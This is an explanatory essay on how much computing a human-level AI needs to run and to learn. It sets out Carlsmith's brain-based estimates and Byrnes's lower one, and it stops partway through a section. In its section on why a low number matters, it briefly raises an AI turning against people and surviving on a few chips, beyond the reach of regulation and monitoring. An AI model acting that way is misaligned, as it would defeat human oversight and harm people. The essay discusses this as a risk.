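# How much computing a human-level model of the world needs, and whether such a model is cheap to learn

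## What is being estimated, and why would a low number matter?

Estimates of the computing behind human thought concern how fast a computer would have to be, and how much memory it would need, to perform mental tasks as well as a person. The mathematician John von Neumann estimated the brain's information processing in 1958, and the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later used such figures to forecast when machines would catch up. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, judged it more likely than not that a million billion arithmetic operations per second would be enough, given the right software. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, gave a lower estimate, with 75% odds that one high-end gaming PC would be enough. (AGI stands for artificial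 general intelligence, a machine with roughly the range of human abilities.) A second question is how much computing it takes to create such a system in the first place.

### Arithmetic, memory and bandwidth

The usual unit of computing work is the floating point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, is the rate of work. A computer running at 1e15 FLOP/s does about 8.6e19 FLOP in a day, just as a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers 2,400 kilometres in a day.

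The notation 1e15 means a 1 followed by fifteen zeros, and 4e8 means 400 million. Estimates in this subject are often trusted only to the nearest order of magnitude, or factor of ten. For scale, Byrnes puts the Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card on sale in 2023, at 8.3e13 FLOP/s, so twelve of them total about 1e15 FLOP/s. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, reaches about 4e17 FLOP/s.

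Fast arithmetic is no use if the numbers arrive late. A computer has to hold its numbers somewhere, and its memory, which engineers measure in bytes of eight bits each, sets how many it can hold. It also has to carry them from memory to the circuits that do the sums, and memory bandwidth, in bytes per second, limits how fast they travel. Engineers combine bandwidth and arithmetic in one rule:

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (bandwidth × FLOP performed per byte fetched)

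Language models show how much the second term can matter. A language model is a neural network, a large array of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights, and it writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The hardware fetches the weights from memory again for every new token, and according to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) it performs only about two FLOP per byte fetched. The RTX 4090 can fetch 1e12 bytes per second, which at that ratio allows about 2e12 FLOP/s, a little over 2% of what the card's arithmetic units could do.

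*MLSYSIM* (2026), a tool that models such hardware, also supports this. For a language model with 8 billion parameters running on one chip, 10% more bandwidth cuts the delay per token by 8.8%, while 10% more peak FLOP/s has no effect. But the bottleneck depends on the task. Patel and Singh (2026) explain in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that a model processes a long prompt in one parallel pass, so each weight is used for many tokens once fetched, and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

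One computing resource can sometimes substitute for another. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a brain simulation whose connection strengths would have filled 10,000 terabytes. He did not have that much memory, so the program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step, doing extra arithmetic instead of storing it. Carlsmith, who recounts the case, assumes that memory and bandwidth are adequate. The 1e15 figure therefore covers only arithmetic, and a machine that reaches it may still fail because it has too little memory or bandwidth.

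### World models

When a ball rolls behind a sofa, a person watching looks to the far end before the ball gets there. To do this, the brain has to keep track of the hidden ball and use its earlier speed and direction to predict where it will go. A world model is an internal representation that supports predictions of this kind, including predictions about one's own actions, such as that the ball will arrive at one's feet if one stands at the far end. Agyei, van der Weel and van der Meer (2016), in *Development of Visual Motion Perception for Prospective Control*, report that from about six months of age, infants seem to anticipate where and when a hidden moving object will reappear. Their default guess is a straight path. *Updating Expectations About Unexpected Object Motion in Infants Later Diagnosed with Autism* used an eye-tracking task in which the object changed direction behind a screen,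 so the researchers could watch infants revise that guess over repeated trials.

The idea of a world model goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and uses it to try out alternatives. *World Models* (2026), a survey, similarly describes a world model as capturing how an environment changes and how those changes depend on an agent's actions. But *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports no consensus on what such a model should predict or how to build one. It proposes defining a world model as a compression of the world's changes under limited computing.

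In the sofa example, two seconds of uncompressed high-definition video take up about 3e9 bits. The ball's position, speed and direction, and the place where the sofa ends, fit into a few hundred bits, and these are nearly all that matters for guessing where the ball will emerge. A compressed representation is a description like this, much shorter than the raw data but with the parts that prediction needs. These few hundred bits cover only this one scene. The general knowledge that lets a brain pick a ball out of a picture, and expect it to go on existing, takes far more bits, and its size is what people mean by the size of a world model.

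A system can predict well without having a coherent model of the world. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes a language model that gave nearly perfect driving directions between points in Manhattan. Its performance collapsed when researchers blocked 1% of the streets. The network had apparently learned a vast patchwork of local rules instead of a street map, which would have been shorter and more robust. So a test for a compact world model has to include situations that the system's training did not cover.

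### What counts as human-level

Machine abilities are so uneven that a single score can't show whether a machine is human-level. According to an essay from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, in December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a perfect score on the AIME, one of the hardest mathematics contests for American high-school students, but got less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders. Anyone who puts a FLOP/s figure on "human-level" therefore has to say which tasks the figure covers.

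Carlsmith defines a task as a specified relation between inputs and outputs, such as solving a complex software problem within an hour of reading its description, or reviewing a randomly chosen submission to the journal *Nature* within a week, about as well as an average reviewer. This definition does not involve consciousness. Byrnes uses a more demanding standard, which is the ability to invent new science and technology as well as von Neumann did. An easier test would not necessarily mean a lower estimate, because Byrnes thinks a scaled-up language model might pass it by brute force, and such a model could be enormous.

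Estimates also differ in whether they give an amount of computing that would be enough or the smallest amount that would be. Carlsmith compares the problem to building a bridge when the only example is an old one across the same river. Counting its bricks shows how many are enough, but not whether a better design would need only a tenth as many. Similarly, most brain-based estimates can show that some amount of computing is enough in principle, but not how much is necessary or whether anyone could find a design that works with that amount.

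### Description length

The description length of some data is the number of bits needed to write the data down in a given language. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (2004) illustrates the idea with three strings of 10,000 bits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times. A one-line program, "print 0001, 2,500 times", produces this string and takes only 184 bits at eight bits a character, because it states the pattern once. The second string comes from tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program for it is much shorter than the string itself. The third has four times as many 0s as 1s in no particular order, and a good code can use this statistical regularity to bring the length down to about 7,200 bits.

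The shortest program that prints the data and then halts has a length known as the data's Kolmogorov complexity. In symbols, for a string *x* and a programming language *U*,

K(*x*) = the length of the shortest program *p* such that *U*, running *p*, outputs *x*

Switching between two general-purpose languages changes K(*x*) by at most a constant that does not depend on *x*. This constant can dominate K(*x*) for short strings but matters little for long ones. A bigger problem is that no program can compute K(*x*) for every *x*. In practice, any compressed file gives an upper bound, though a better compression method may always give a lower one.

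Real data mix pattern with noise, and so statisticians often split the description in two:

total length = L(H) + L(D | H)

Here L(H) is the length of a hypothesis H, and L(D | H) is the length of the data D when described using H. Grünwald's example is a table of the times that objects take to fall from various heights. One can write down Newton's law once, list the heights, and record only the small differences between the measured times and the law's predictions. A more elaborate hypothesis increases L(H) but may reduce L(D | H), and the best hypothesis minimizes their sum. For a world model, H is the model and D is a lifetime of sights and sounds.

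### Running cost, information held and learning cost

Much confusion in this subject comes from treating three different quantities as one. A system's running requirements are the FLOP/s and memory that the finished system needs to work at human speed. Its information content is the length of the shortest description of what it knows. Its learning compute is the total FLOP used to obtain that knowledge, whether through training, living or evolution.

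The digits of pi show how the three differ. A short program can print them, so they contain very little information. Printing a trillion digits takes far more computation than printing ten, though the program is almost the same length. Someone who saw only the digits, without knowing they were related to circles, might search for a long time before finding the program.

For neural networks, we can estimate the gaps numerically. A standard approximation, which *ÜberWeb* (2026) uses to compare open models, is that training takes 6 × parameters × training tokens FLOP. Of the six FLOP per parameter per token, two are used to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. A trained network only makes predictions, so it needs about two. Some networks use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count in either calculation. For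 example, the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro model has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens.

| Model | Arithmetic at 10 tokens per second | Storage at 2 bytes per parameter | Learning cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B (Meta) | 1.6e11 FLOP/s | 16 GB | 7.2e23 FLOP |
| Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | 1.6e11 FLOP/s | 16 GB | 1.7e24 FLOP |
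| LLaMA-3 70B (Meta) | 1.4e12 FLOP/s | 140 GB | 6.3e24 FLOP |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.8e11 FLOP/s | 3,200 GB | at least 9.4e24 FLOP |

At ten tokens a second, which is faster than most people talk, LLaMA-3 70B would have to write without a break for about 140,000 years before running it used as much arithmetic as training it did. Storage, arithmetic per token and training compute also don't always rise together. The two 8-billion-parameter models need the same storage and the same arithmetic per token, but one took more than twice as much computing to train. DeepSeek's model does less arithmetic per token than LLaMA-3 70B but takes up 23 times the space. The gap between running and training also appears outside language models. Carlsmith cites an image classifier, ResNet-152, that uses about 1e10 FLOP on each picture and took about 1e19 FLOP to train.

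The storage column gives only an upper limit on the information a model holds. Patel and Singh describe methods that compress each weight to three or four bits with minimal loss of accuracy, which would shrink LLaMA-3 70B from 140 gigabytes to about 35. Byrnes gives the extreme case of a network with 1e11 parameters, random starting values and a single token of training. Its file is as large as a fully trained network's, but the network has learned almost nothing. If a random-number program supplied the starting values, a few lines of code would describe the whole file.

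### Why a low number would matter

Byrnes gives four reasons to care about how much computing a human-level AI needs to run. Some people hope that regulation and monitoring will keep anyone from building a dangerous one, which is more realistic if it needs thousands of specialised chips than if it fits on a gaming PC. An AI that turned against people could also more easily keep running without an industrial civilisation if it needed only a few chips. A low estimate would also refute sceptics who think human-level AI will never come because it would need impossibly large amounts of computing and electricity. Finally, some people argue for developing AGI early, before the "compute overhang" grows. This is the stock of existing chips on which a new algorithm could run at once. If one gaming card is enough, the overhang is already huge and the argument is much weaker.

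Byrnes argues that a low number would matter even if larger systems always outdo smaller ones, because some abilities, such as causing a pandemic, have an absolute threshold, and the owners of the larger systems may fail to use them for defence. Byrnes also doubts that the first human-level systems will be wasteful and need the largest computers in the world, whatever later versions need. Far more people experiment on small machines than on large ones, so Byrnes expects the discovery to come from them. That is a guess, and the amount of computing needed to run such a system cannot settle it alone.

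If training such a system from scratch were expensive, few could afford to do it, which would offer some protection. Byrnes expects that protection to be temporary, because the weights of a trained system will eventually leak, and anyone with a copy has to pay only to run it.

The amount of computing needed for learning matters more in a different argument. Ruthenis (2025), in *Research Agenda*, wants to build a compact world model that people could read like a large piece of software, and takes the modest amount of computing people use to form their own world models as evidence that an efficient search for one is possible. If human-level thinking takes little computing to run, or little for a child to acquire, does it follow that a search that doesn't start with a brain would also need little computing to find a compact world model?

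## How much computing does a human brain do?

Researchers can estimate how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do a brain's tasks, but they can't look up a brain's own FLOP/s as they would a graphics card's, because a brain doesn't add and multiply decimal numbers. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of the longer study, describes four ways of making this estimate. The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to imitate the brain's cells. The functional method starts with the computation a program uses to do the work of one part of the brain, and scales it up to the whole brain. The limit method uses the brain's energy supply to look for an upper limit, and the communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy and consulted more than 30 experts, puts the most weight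 on the mechanistic method.

### Counting spikes at synapses

The human brain has about 100 billion neurons, cells that send one another brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels down a neuron's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There it can release chemicals that raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage. If that voltage crosses a threshold, the receiving neuron sends a spike too.

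A process inside a cell can affect how well a person performs a task only if it changes the signals that the cell sends out. Carlsmith therefore reasons that a program could leave out most of a cell's chemistry as long as it got those signals right. The total has three parts:

total FLOP/s = neuron signalling + learning + other kinds of signalling

Neuron signalling includes both the effect of spikes at synapses and the process that determines when a neuron fires. The cost at the synapses is

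synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike arriving at a synapse

Low end: 1e14 × 0.1 × 1 = 1e13 FLOP/s

High end: 1e15 × 1 × 100 = 1e17 FLOP/s

The synapse count is based on an assumed 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. Anatomists have trouble narrowing this range because synapses are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death.

The firing rate is more contentious. Many older estimates assumed 10 or even 100 spikes a second. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1, mainly because spikes use energy. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex has enough energy for an average of about 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, or 0.94 if every uncertain number is set to minimize the energy per spike. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Direct recordings give higher rates. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*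 (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues), a survey of attempts to copy brains in software, puts typical baseline rates in human recordings at 0.5 to 4 spikes a second. But electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells, and by one estimate more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent. The energy argument therefore seems the better guide to the average. If it is wrong and the true average is 10, the top of the range rises to 1e18 FLOP/s.

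The low figure of one FLOP per spike comes from treating a synapse as a single number, its strength. When a spike arrives, the program does one addition, adding this number to the receiving neuron's voltage. Eight bits of precision would probably be enough, since most estimates of how finely synapses and voltages vary come to seven bits or less. But real synapses sometimes fail to release any neurotransmitter, and the current they let through rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP per spike for that rise and fall, which is well within Carlsmith's high figure of 100.

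This calculation also assumes that a synapse needs computation only when a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With steps of one millisecond, that makes 1e17 to 1e18 updates a second, which must then be multiplied by the number of FLOP per update. Carlsmith regards the wasted computation as an engineering problem, not a fact about the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that computing synapses only when spikes arrive would reduce the computation needed for a human-scale simulation by several orders of magnitude, but warn that few software tools support this yet.

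### When neurons fire, and how they learn

Working out when neurons fire may take roughly as much computing as processing the spikes that reach synapses. There are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but a program may have to check each neuron a thousand times a second, while the average synapse receives at most about one spike a second.

The computing required depends on how detailed the neuron model is. The simplest option is the unit used in artificial neural networks, which adds up its inputs and returns the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. At one FLOP every 10 milliseconds, 1e11 such units need 1e13 FLOP/s. Izhikevich's model, which has two equations and can imitate many real firing patterns, takes 13 FLOP per millisecond, or about 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which represents the flow of different ions through the cell's membrane, takes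 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, or about 1e17 FLOP/s for the brain.

Carlsmith thinks Hodgkin–Huxley is probably more than is needed, so he uses 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s for firing as well. Some of the evidence comes from attempts to predict what neurons do. A small two-layer network explained 94% of the variation in the output of a detailed model of a cortical neuron, and a single-layer network explained 82%. A three-layer network predicted the spikes of salamander retina cells with a correlation above 0.7, compared with about 0.8 between the cells' responses to repeated images.

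These results are encouraging but limited. Many come from tissue in a dish, and no one can yet record all the inputs to a neuron in a living brain. High accuracy can also be misleading. Carlsmith compares it to predicting a conversation's common sounds, changes of volume and turn-taking. Someone could do that quite well without being able to produce one meaningful sentence.

Learning takes additional computing because experience changes the strengths of synapses and the properties of neurons. Some of these changes are too rare to add much to the total. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of the tiny spines on which many synapses sit appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Other changes happen within milliseconds. A simple rule that strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity on its two sides might take three to five FLOP per update. Experts Carlsmith consulted estimated that gradient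 descent, the usual way of training artificial networks, adds about as much computing as running the network takes. Under the approximation used for language models, it adds twice as much. A more complex synapse model, designed to let new memories form without wiping out old ones, might multiply the computing needed by 2 to 30.

Energy use also suggests that learning adds only a modest amount of computing. Ordinary neuron signalling uses more than half of the cortex's energy, leaving less than half for learning and everything else. If energy tracks computing, including learning less than doubles the total. That assumption is doubtful, because a process that uses very little energy can take a lot of computing to simulate. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, the same range as for the synapses' ordinary signalling.

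Adding the three ranges gives 3e13 to 3e17 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith rounds to 1e13 to 1e17. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist he consulted, questioned the top of this range. He suggested that the brain may also learn by adjusting its ion channels, the pores that let charged particles through a neuron's membrane. There are far more ion channels than synapses, so learning could take much more computing. Carlsmith accepts that such possibilities can't be ruled out while we don't know how the brain learns, but he doesn't think this makes a large number the best guess.

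### Scaling up from part of the brain

The functional method avoids most of these questions about cells. If a program can already do the work of one part of the brain, dividing the computing it uses by that part's share of the brain gives an estimate for the whole brain.

Moravec applied this to the retina, the layer of nerve tissue in the eye that does the first stage of visual processing. He took its job to be detecting edges and motion, and estimated that a computer could do this with 1e9 calculations a second. He multiplied by about 100,000 to cover the rest of the brain, which gave 1e14. Carlsmith finds that the multiplier could be anywhere from 1,000 to a million, depending on whether one compares the retina and the brain by mass, volume, energy use, neurons or synapses. With Moravec's figure for the retina, that range gives between 1e12 and 1e15 calculations a second for the brain.

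The starting figure may also be too low. A retina can anticipate motion, signal that something expected has failed to appear, and adjust to changes in the light. Deep neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully need something like 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s, which scales up to 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives these estimates little weight because no one has shown that such large networks are necessary, and because the retina is more specialised than most of the brain and changes less with experience.

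The visual cortex, which processes images after they leave the eye, offers another starting point. EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, uses about 1e9 FLOP per picture. People recognise about ten images a second, so matching their speed takes 1e10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith then needs two more numbers, and calls his choices for them very made-up. The first is how much more computing the network would need to be as good as a person. The second is what fraction of the brain does this kind of work. The middle case multiplies the cost by 100 and assumes that the task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain:

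(1e10 × 100) ÷ 0.001 = 1e15 FLOP/s

(1e10 × 100) ÷ 0.0001 = 1e16 FLOP/s

More extreme choices give results from 1e13 to 3e17. The visual cortex also helps with movement, prediction and learning, and image classifiers make mistakes that no person would, so either number could be badly off. The calculation is more useful for checking whether a high estimate is plausible. Getting well above 1e17 FLOP/s for the whole brain requires assuming that the image classifier does only about a thousandth of the computing needed to match 1% of the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. Carlsmith takes this as weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't far too low.

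Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain does 1e14 calculations a second by scaling up a program that locates sounds, and 1e15 by scaling up a simulation of part of the cerebellum. The cerebellum simulation needed 1e8 calculations a second for 10,000 neurons, or 10,000 per neuron. Kurzweil multiplied that by 1e11 neurons. Of these functional estimates, the cerebellum one is closest to the mechanistic method, because it scales up a simulation of neurons rather than a program that performs a task in its own way.

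### Energy and communication

The limit method starts from physics. Landauer's principle states that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this comes to 1.38e-23 × 310 × 0.69, or about 3e-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which is 20 joules a second, so the most bits it could erase is

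20 ÷ 3e-21 ≈ 7e21 bits per second

An ideal computer using as much power as the brain could do 7e21 FLOP/s if each operation erased just one bit. It could do about 1e21 FLOP/s with 8-bit operations, and about 1e19 FLOP/s with multiplication circuits designed like today's.

Landauer's principle doesn't set a strict ceiling on the computing needed to match the brain, because it limits how many bits a system erases, and in theory a computer can do arbitrarily complicated calculations while erasing very few. Still, several of the experts whom Carlsmith consulted were confident that imitating the brain could not take more FLOP than the number of bits the brain can erase, mainly because biological hardware is nowhere near the physical limit. According to a 1998 estimate, synapses and cells use 1e5 to 1e8 times the minimum energy for the information they handle. At those rates, 20 watts would be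 enough for only about 7e13 to 7e16 bits a second. This argument seems stronger than one from Landauer's principle alone, but it depends on measurements of cells as well as a law of physics.

The communication method assumes that a well-designed system can move about as much data as its calculating parts can use. The computer scientist Paul Christiano estimated that the brain communicates no better than an Nvidia V100, a graphics processor that reaches about 1e14 FLOP/s, so it may not compute more than a V100 either. AI Impacts, a research group, treated each spike crossing a synapse as one step along a link in a network and estimated 2e13 to 6e14 steps a second. Supercomputers do 500 to 600 FLOP for each step, which puts the brain at 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 100, and Carlsmith did not check either of them.

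### What Carlsmith concluded

Carlsmith concludes that 1e15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the human brain at its tasks, if someone can write the software, which could be extremely difficult. He puts the probability that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is required below 10%.

These are judgements, not measurements, and they leave a lot of uncertainty. Someone who accepts both could still think there is a 40% chance that the brain's tasks need more than 1e15 FLOP/s. Even 1e18 would not be very surprising.

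The 1e15 figure is also only an amount judged sufficient, and far less might be enough, as with the bricks in the old bridge. Carlsmith finds the reasons for going below the range of 1e13 to 1e17 more compelling than the reasons for going above it. Neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's work, and evolution had to build the brain from slow parts, with limited energy, and without ever redesigning it from scratch. Byrnes takes this argument further and reaches a lower estimate. Christiano, however, expects that for at least some tasks the brain's methods use most of its resources and are nearly as efficient as possible. If so, the brain's computing would be a better guide to the minimum needed than the bridge analogy suggests.

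### The case for higher numbers

The strongest evidence for a much larger figure comes from dendrites, the branches on which neurons receive their inputs. Dendrites can produce spikes of their own, though the simplest models treat them as wires that carry signals to the cell body. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as the cell body. Spikes use scarce energy, so these probably have some function.

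In a 2020 preprint, David Beniaguev and colleagues tried to find out how complex a single neuron is. They trained artificial neural networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the output of a detailed computer model of a neuron from the cortex. They needed a network with seven layers. By Carlsmith's calculation, the first layer takes about 5.7 million multiply-and-add steps per simulated millisecond and the other six take 3.4 million, which rounds to 10 million. Each step is two FLOP, so

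1e7 × 2 × 1,000 = 2e10 FLOP/s for one neuron

2e10 × 1e11 = 2e21 FLOP/s for the brain

Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, whose effects on a neuron last unusually long. When the researchers removed these receptors' currents from the detailed model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could predict it.

The figure of 2e21 FLOP/s is an upper bound on the computing needed to imitate the detailed model, because a smaller network might do as well. Beniaguev and colleagues thought this likely and released their data so that others could look for one. Their network also had to predict the exact timing of spikes and the voltage in between, while the brain may often need only the rate of firing. And something can take a supercomputer to predict, as a hurricane does, without being able to do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing a real neuron's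 abilities directly, by teaching it a task that such a network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that a neuron could learn one. If a neuron did, the case for a high estimate would be much stronger.

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested a more general argument that dendrites can't add much to the computing required. In many models, a dendrite adds up its inputs and passes the sum through a simple curve. If each addition takes one FLOP and each curve takes ten, a neuron with 1,000 inputs and no dendritic processing takes 1,010 FLOP per update. Splitting the inputs among ten branches, each with its own curve, brings this to 1,120. Because dendrites branch like a tree, there can't be more of these curves than inputs, so they can raise the total by at most a factor of about 11.

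But this compares two neurons that process all their inputs at every step, while the budget of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s includes computing for synapses only when spikes arrive. A neuron with 1,000 inputs, each receiving one spike a second, gets on average one spike per millisecond, which takes as little as one FLOP to process. If the program also has to work out 100 dendritic curves every millisecond, at ten FLOP each, it needs about 1,000 times as much computing. So the tree argument is reassuring only if a program can skip most of those updates. Carlsmith thinks this may be possible, and says dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computing it takes to model firing.

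Later work hasn't settled the matter. Zanichelli and colleagues write that simulating a neuron as two to five separate sections, called compartments, may be enough in many situations to capture how its dendrites and cell body interact. They add that highly detailed models could need hundreds of compartments, which would increase the computing proportionally.

Chemical signalling is another possible reason for a higher number. Besides the fast-acting chemicals that cross synapses, neurons release larger molecules called neuropeptides, which drift through the fluid between cells and affect whole groups of them. Roundworms that lack particular neuropeptides have many behavioural defects, but Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody yet understands how much these molecules contribute to the brain's information processing overall.

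But an important signal can take little computation to simulate. Neuropeptides act slowly, and releasing a single packet of them may take about 400 spikes. A program could represent their effect as a few numbers that change over seconds and apply to many cells at once. Carlsmith makes a similar argument about glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, some of which respond to activity at synapses. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each uses only 3% as much energy. Even if simulating a glial cell took as much computation as simulating a neuron, including them all would only about double the total.

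The argument is weaker for electrical synapses, which let current pass directly between neurons. They are fast, so a simulation may have to update them every millisecond. In that case, they would account for most of the computing unless they were about 1,000 times rarer than chemical synapses. Carlsmith expects them to add little to the total, but mostly because neuroscientists seem to treat them as minor.

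### How much detail to copy

Zanichelli and colleagues cite a range of 1e15 to 1e30 FLOP/s for running a human brain in software, from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. The gap of 15 orders of magnitude mostly reflects different choices about how much of the brain's detail to copy, rather than disagreement about the brain itself.

| What the program reproduces | FLOP/s for a whole brain |
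|---|---|
| A simple artificial unit for each neuron | 1e13 |
| Izhikevich's two-equation neuron | 1e15 |
| A Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, with ion flows | 1e17 |
| A deep network's imitation of a detailed neuron | 2e21 |
| The detailed neuron model itself | very roughly 1e24 |
| The states of protein complexes | 1e27 |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 1e43 |

The first five rows are Carlsmith's estimates, and cover only the computing needed to work out when neurons fire. He takes the last two from the 2008 roadmap, whose most detailed level is far above 1e30. Such a list has no natural end, because a simulation can always include more physics. Simulating every atom in a pocket calculator while it adds two numbers would take an astronomical number of operations, even though the addition itself takes only a handful.

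The right row depends on the purpose. Zanichelli and colleagues define an emulation as a model that reproduces a brain's internal causes and effects, as well as its outputs, at a chosen level of detail. Preserving a particular person's memories may require a great deal of that detail. A machine that reviews scientific papers needs only the right outputs, so there is no reason to model a protein unless leaving it out makes the reviews worse. Estimates for emulation are therefore poor evidence about how much computing human-level thinking requires.

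Existing simulations also show that computing power alone doesn't produce thought. In 2021, researchers ran a model of the human cerebellum with 68 billion neurons on Japan's K computer, and checked that it could reproduce a reflexive eye movement. It ran 578 times slower than real time on a machine capable of 1.1e16 FLOP/s, so running it in real time at the same efficiency would have taken about 6.5e18 FLOP/s. A later model had 86 billion neurons, as many as a whole human brain, and ran at least 65 times slower than real time on about 14,000 graphics processors. Its developers fitted it to brain scans, and it could predict how people would rate emotional images. Neither model came near human abilities, because no one has a map of the connections in a human brain to build from.

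### How independent the estimates are

Many estimates fall within a factor of 100 or so of 1e15 FLOP/s, but they are mostly not independent. Carlsmith lists nine earlier estimates, from 1989 to 2017, that all multiply the number of synapses by a firing rate. They range from about 1e12 to 1e17, mainly because they use different counts and rates. If a spike at a synapse is the wrong thing to count, all nine are wrong.

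Zanichelli and colleagues' 2025 report cites Carlsmith's 2020 study for its claim that two to five compartments per neuron may be enough. It cites the study again to justify the five-compartment neuron in the more complex of its two scenarios, as likely to capture what dendrites compute. The report doesn't adopt Carlsmith's figure of 1e15 FLOP/s, and it calls the hardware requirements for emulation "radically uncertain". But it repeats his judgement on dendrites, where his figure is most vulnerable, so it isn't independent support on that point. Both also take the computing requirements of standard neuron models from the same 2004 paper by Izhikevich, which Carlsmith says he did not verify. The lifetime estimate multiplies the brain's FLOP/s by the seconds of growing up, so any error in the FLOP/s figure changes it by the same factor.

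Expert opinion is also less independent than it looks. Carlsmith did not seek a representative sample, and he suspects that the experts who agreed to talk to him leaned towards low estimates. Many told him that researchers' views on this question, sometimes including their own, come partly from gut feeling or from the tradition they trained in.

The functional method is the best check on the mechanistic one, because the computing an image classifier needs doesn't depend on any count of synapses. The two ranges overlap, but this is only weak support for 1e15 FLOP/s, since the overlap depends on the numbers Carlsmith admits to making up. Zanichelli and colleagues propose a better test, which is to build detailed models of the brains of worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies and find out which details the models need to behave like the animals. When Carlsmith wrote, no simulation of even the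 roundworm, which has 302 neurons and has had a wiring map since 1986, behaved like the real animal across a wide range of situations. By 2025, models could reproduce some of its specific behaviours.

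## Could human-level thinking need far less computing than the brain uses?

A program doesn't have to copy the brain to think as well as a person. Some of what the brain does may only make up for its slow, noisy cells, and a program on a fast chip could skip it. Carlsmith's estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s comes mainly from counting events in cells, so it may include a lot of this extra work. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes reduces the figure to 1e14 FLOP/s, which he considers a very conservative upper bound.

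### Byrnes's estimate, step by step

Byrnes asks how much computing it would take to run an AI that does science as well as von Neumann did, once the method for building such an AI has been widely known for three years. He starts with Carlsmith's count of spikes at synapses.

Carlsmith allows 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, and Byrnes keeps only the lower figure. He traces the higher one to an unexplained number in a talk by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, and to a calculation that rounded up several quantities at once. That calculation also treated every neuron as a cortical pyramidal cell, a type with thousands of synapses, which many neurons are not. Byrnes prefers a firing rate of 0.1 spikes a second to 1, because the fastest-firing cells are small and should count for little in an average over synapses. He still leaves room for the higher rate:

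1e14 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 1e13 to 1e14 spikes through synapses per second

Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each of these, and Byrnes settles on 1. Byrnes cites a model of pyramidal cells that, in simplified form, divides a dendrite's synapses into clusters of about ten. The dendrite spikes if all the synapses in any one cluster are active at once, so the cell computes an AND within each cluster and an OR between clusters. These single-bit operations are much simpler than adding decimal numbers, so a spike might take far less than one FLOP. Byrnes treats the model only as suggestive, since he strongly suspects that dendrites do other things too.

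Other estimates are much higher. The researcher known as Davidad argued for 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, or 1e17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. An engineer who works on AI chips multiplied 68 billion neurons by 1,000 connections and 1,000 updates a second, and got 6.8e16 operations a second. The engineer's synapse count, 6.8e13, is slightly below Byrnes's, but the engineer updates every synapse each millisecond, while Byrnes counts only the spikes that arrive.

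Byrnes's estimate also doesn't separately count the computing needed to work out when neurons fire. By Carlsmith's figures, this would add only 1e13 FLOP/s with the simplest artificial unit, but 1e15 with Izhikevich's model neuron, which is ten times Byrnes's ceiling. If thinking depends on that much detail, the ceiling is too low unless a program can think without simulating neurons.

### Simulating a machine and doing its job

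Byrnes thinks human-level thinking could need far less computing than the brain uses, and illustrates why with a pocket calculator. A laptop's processor can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock cycles. Simulating a calculator chip as it multiplies them would take orders of magnitude longer, because the laptop would have to keep track of the chip's thousands of transistors and wires.

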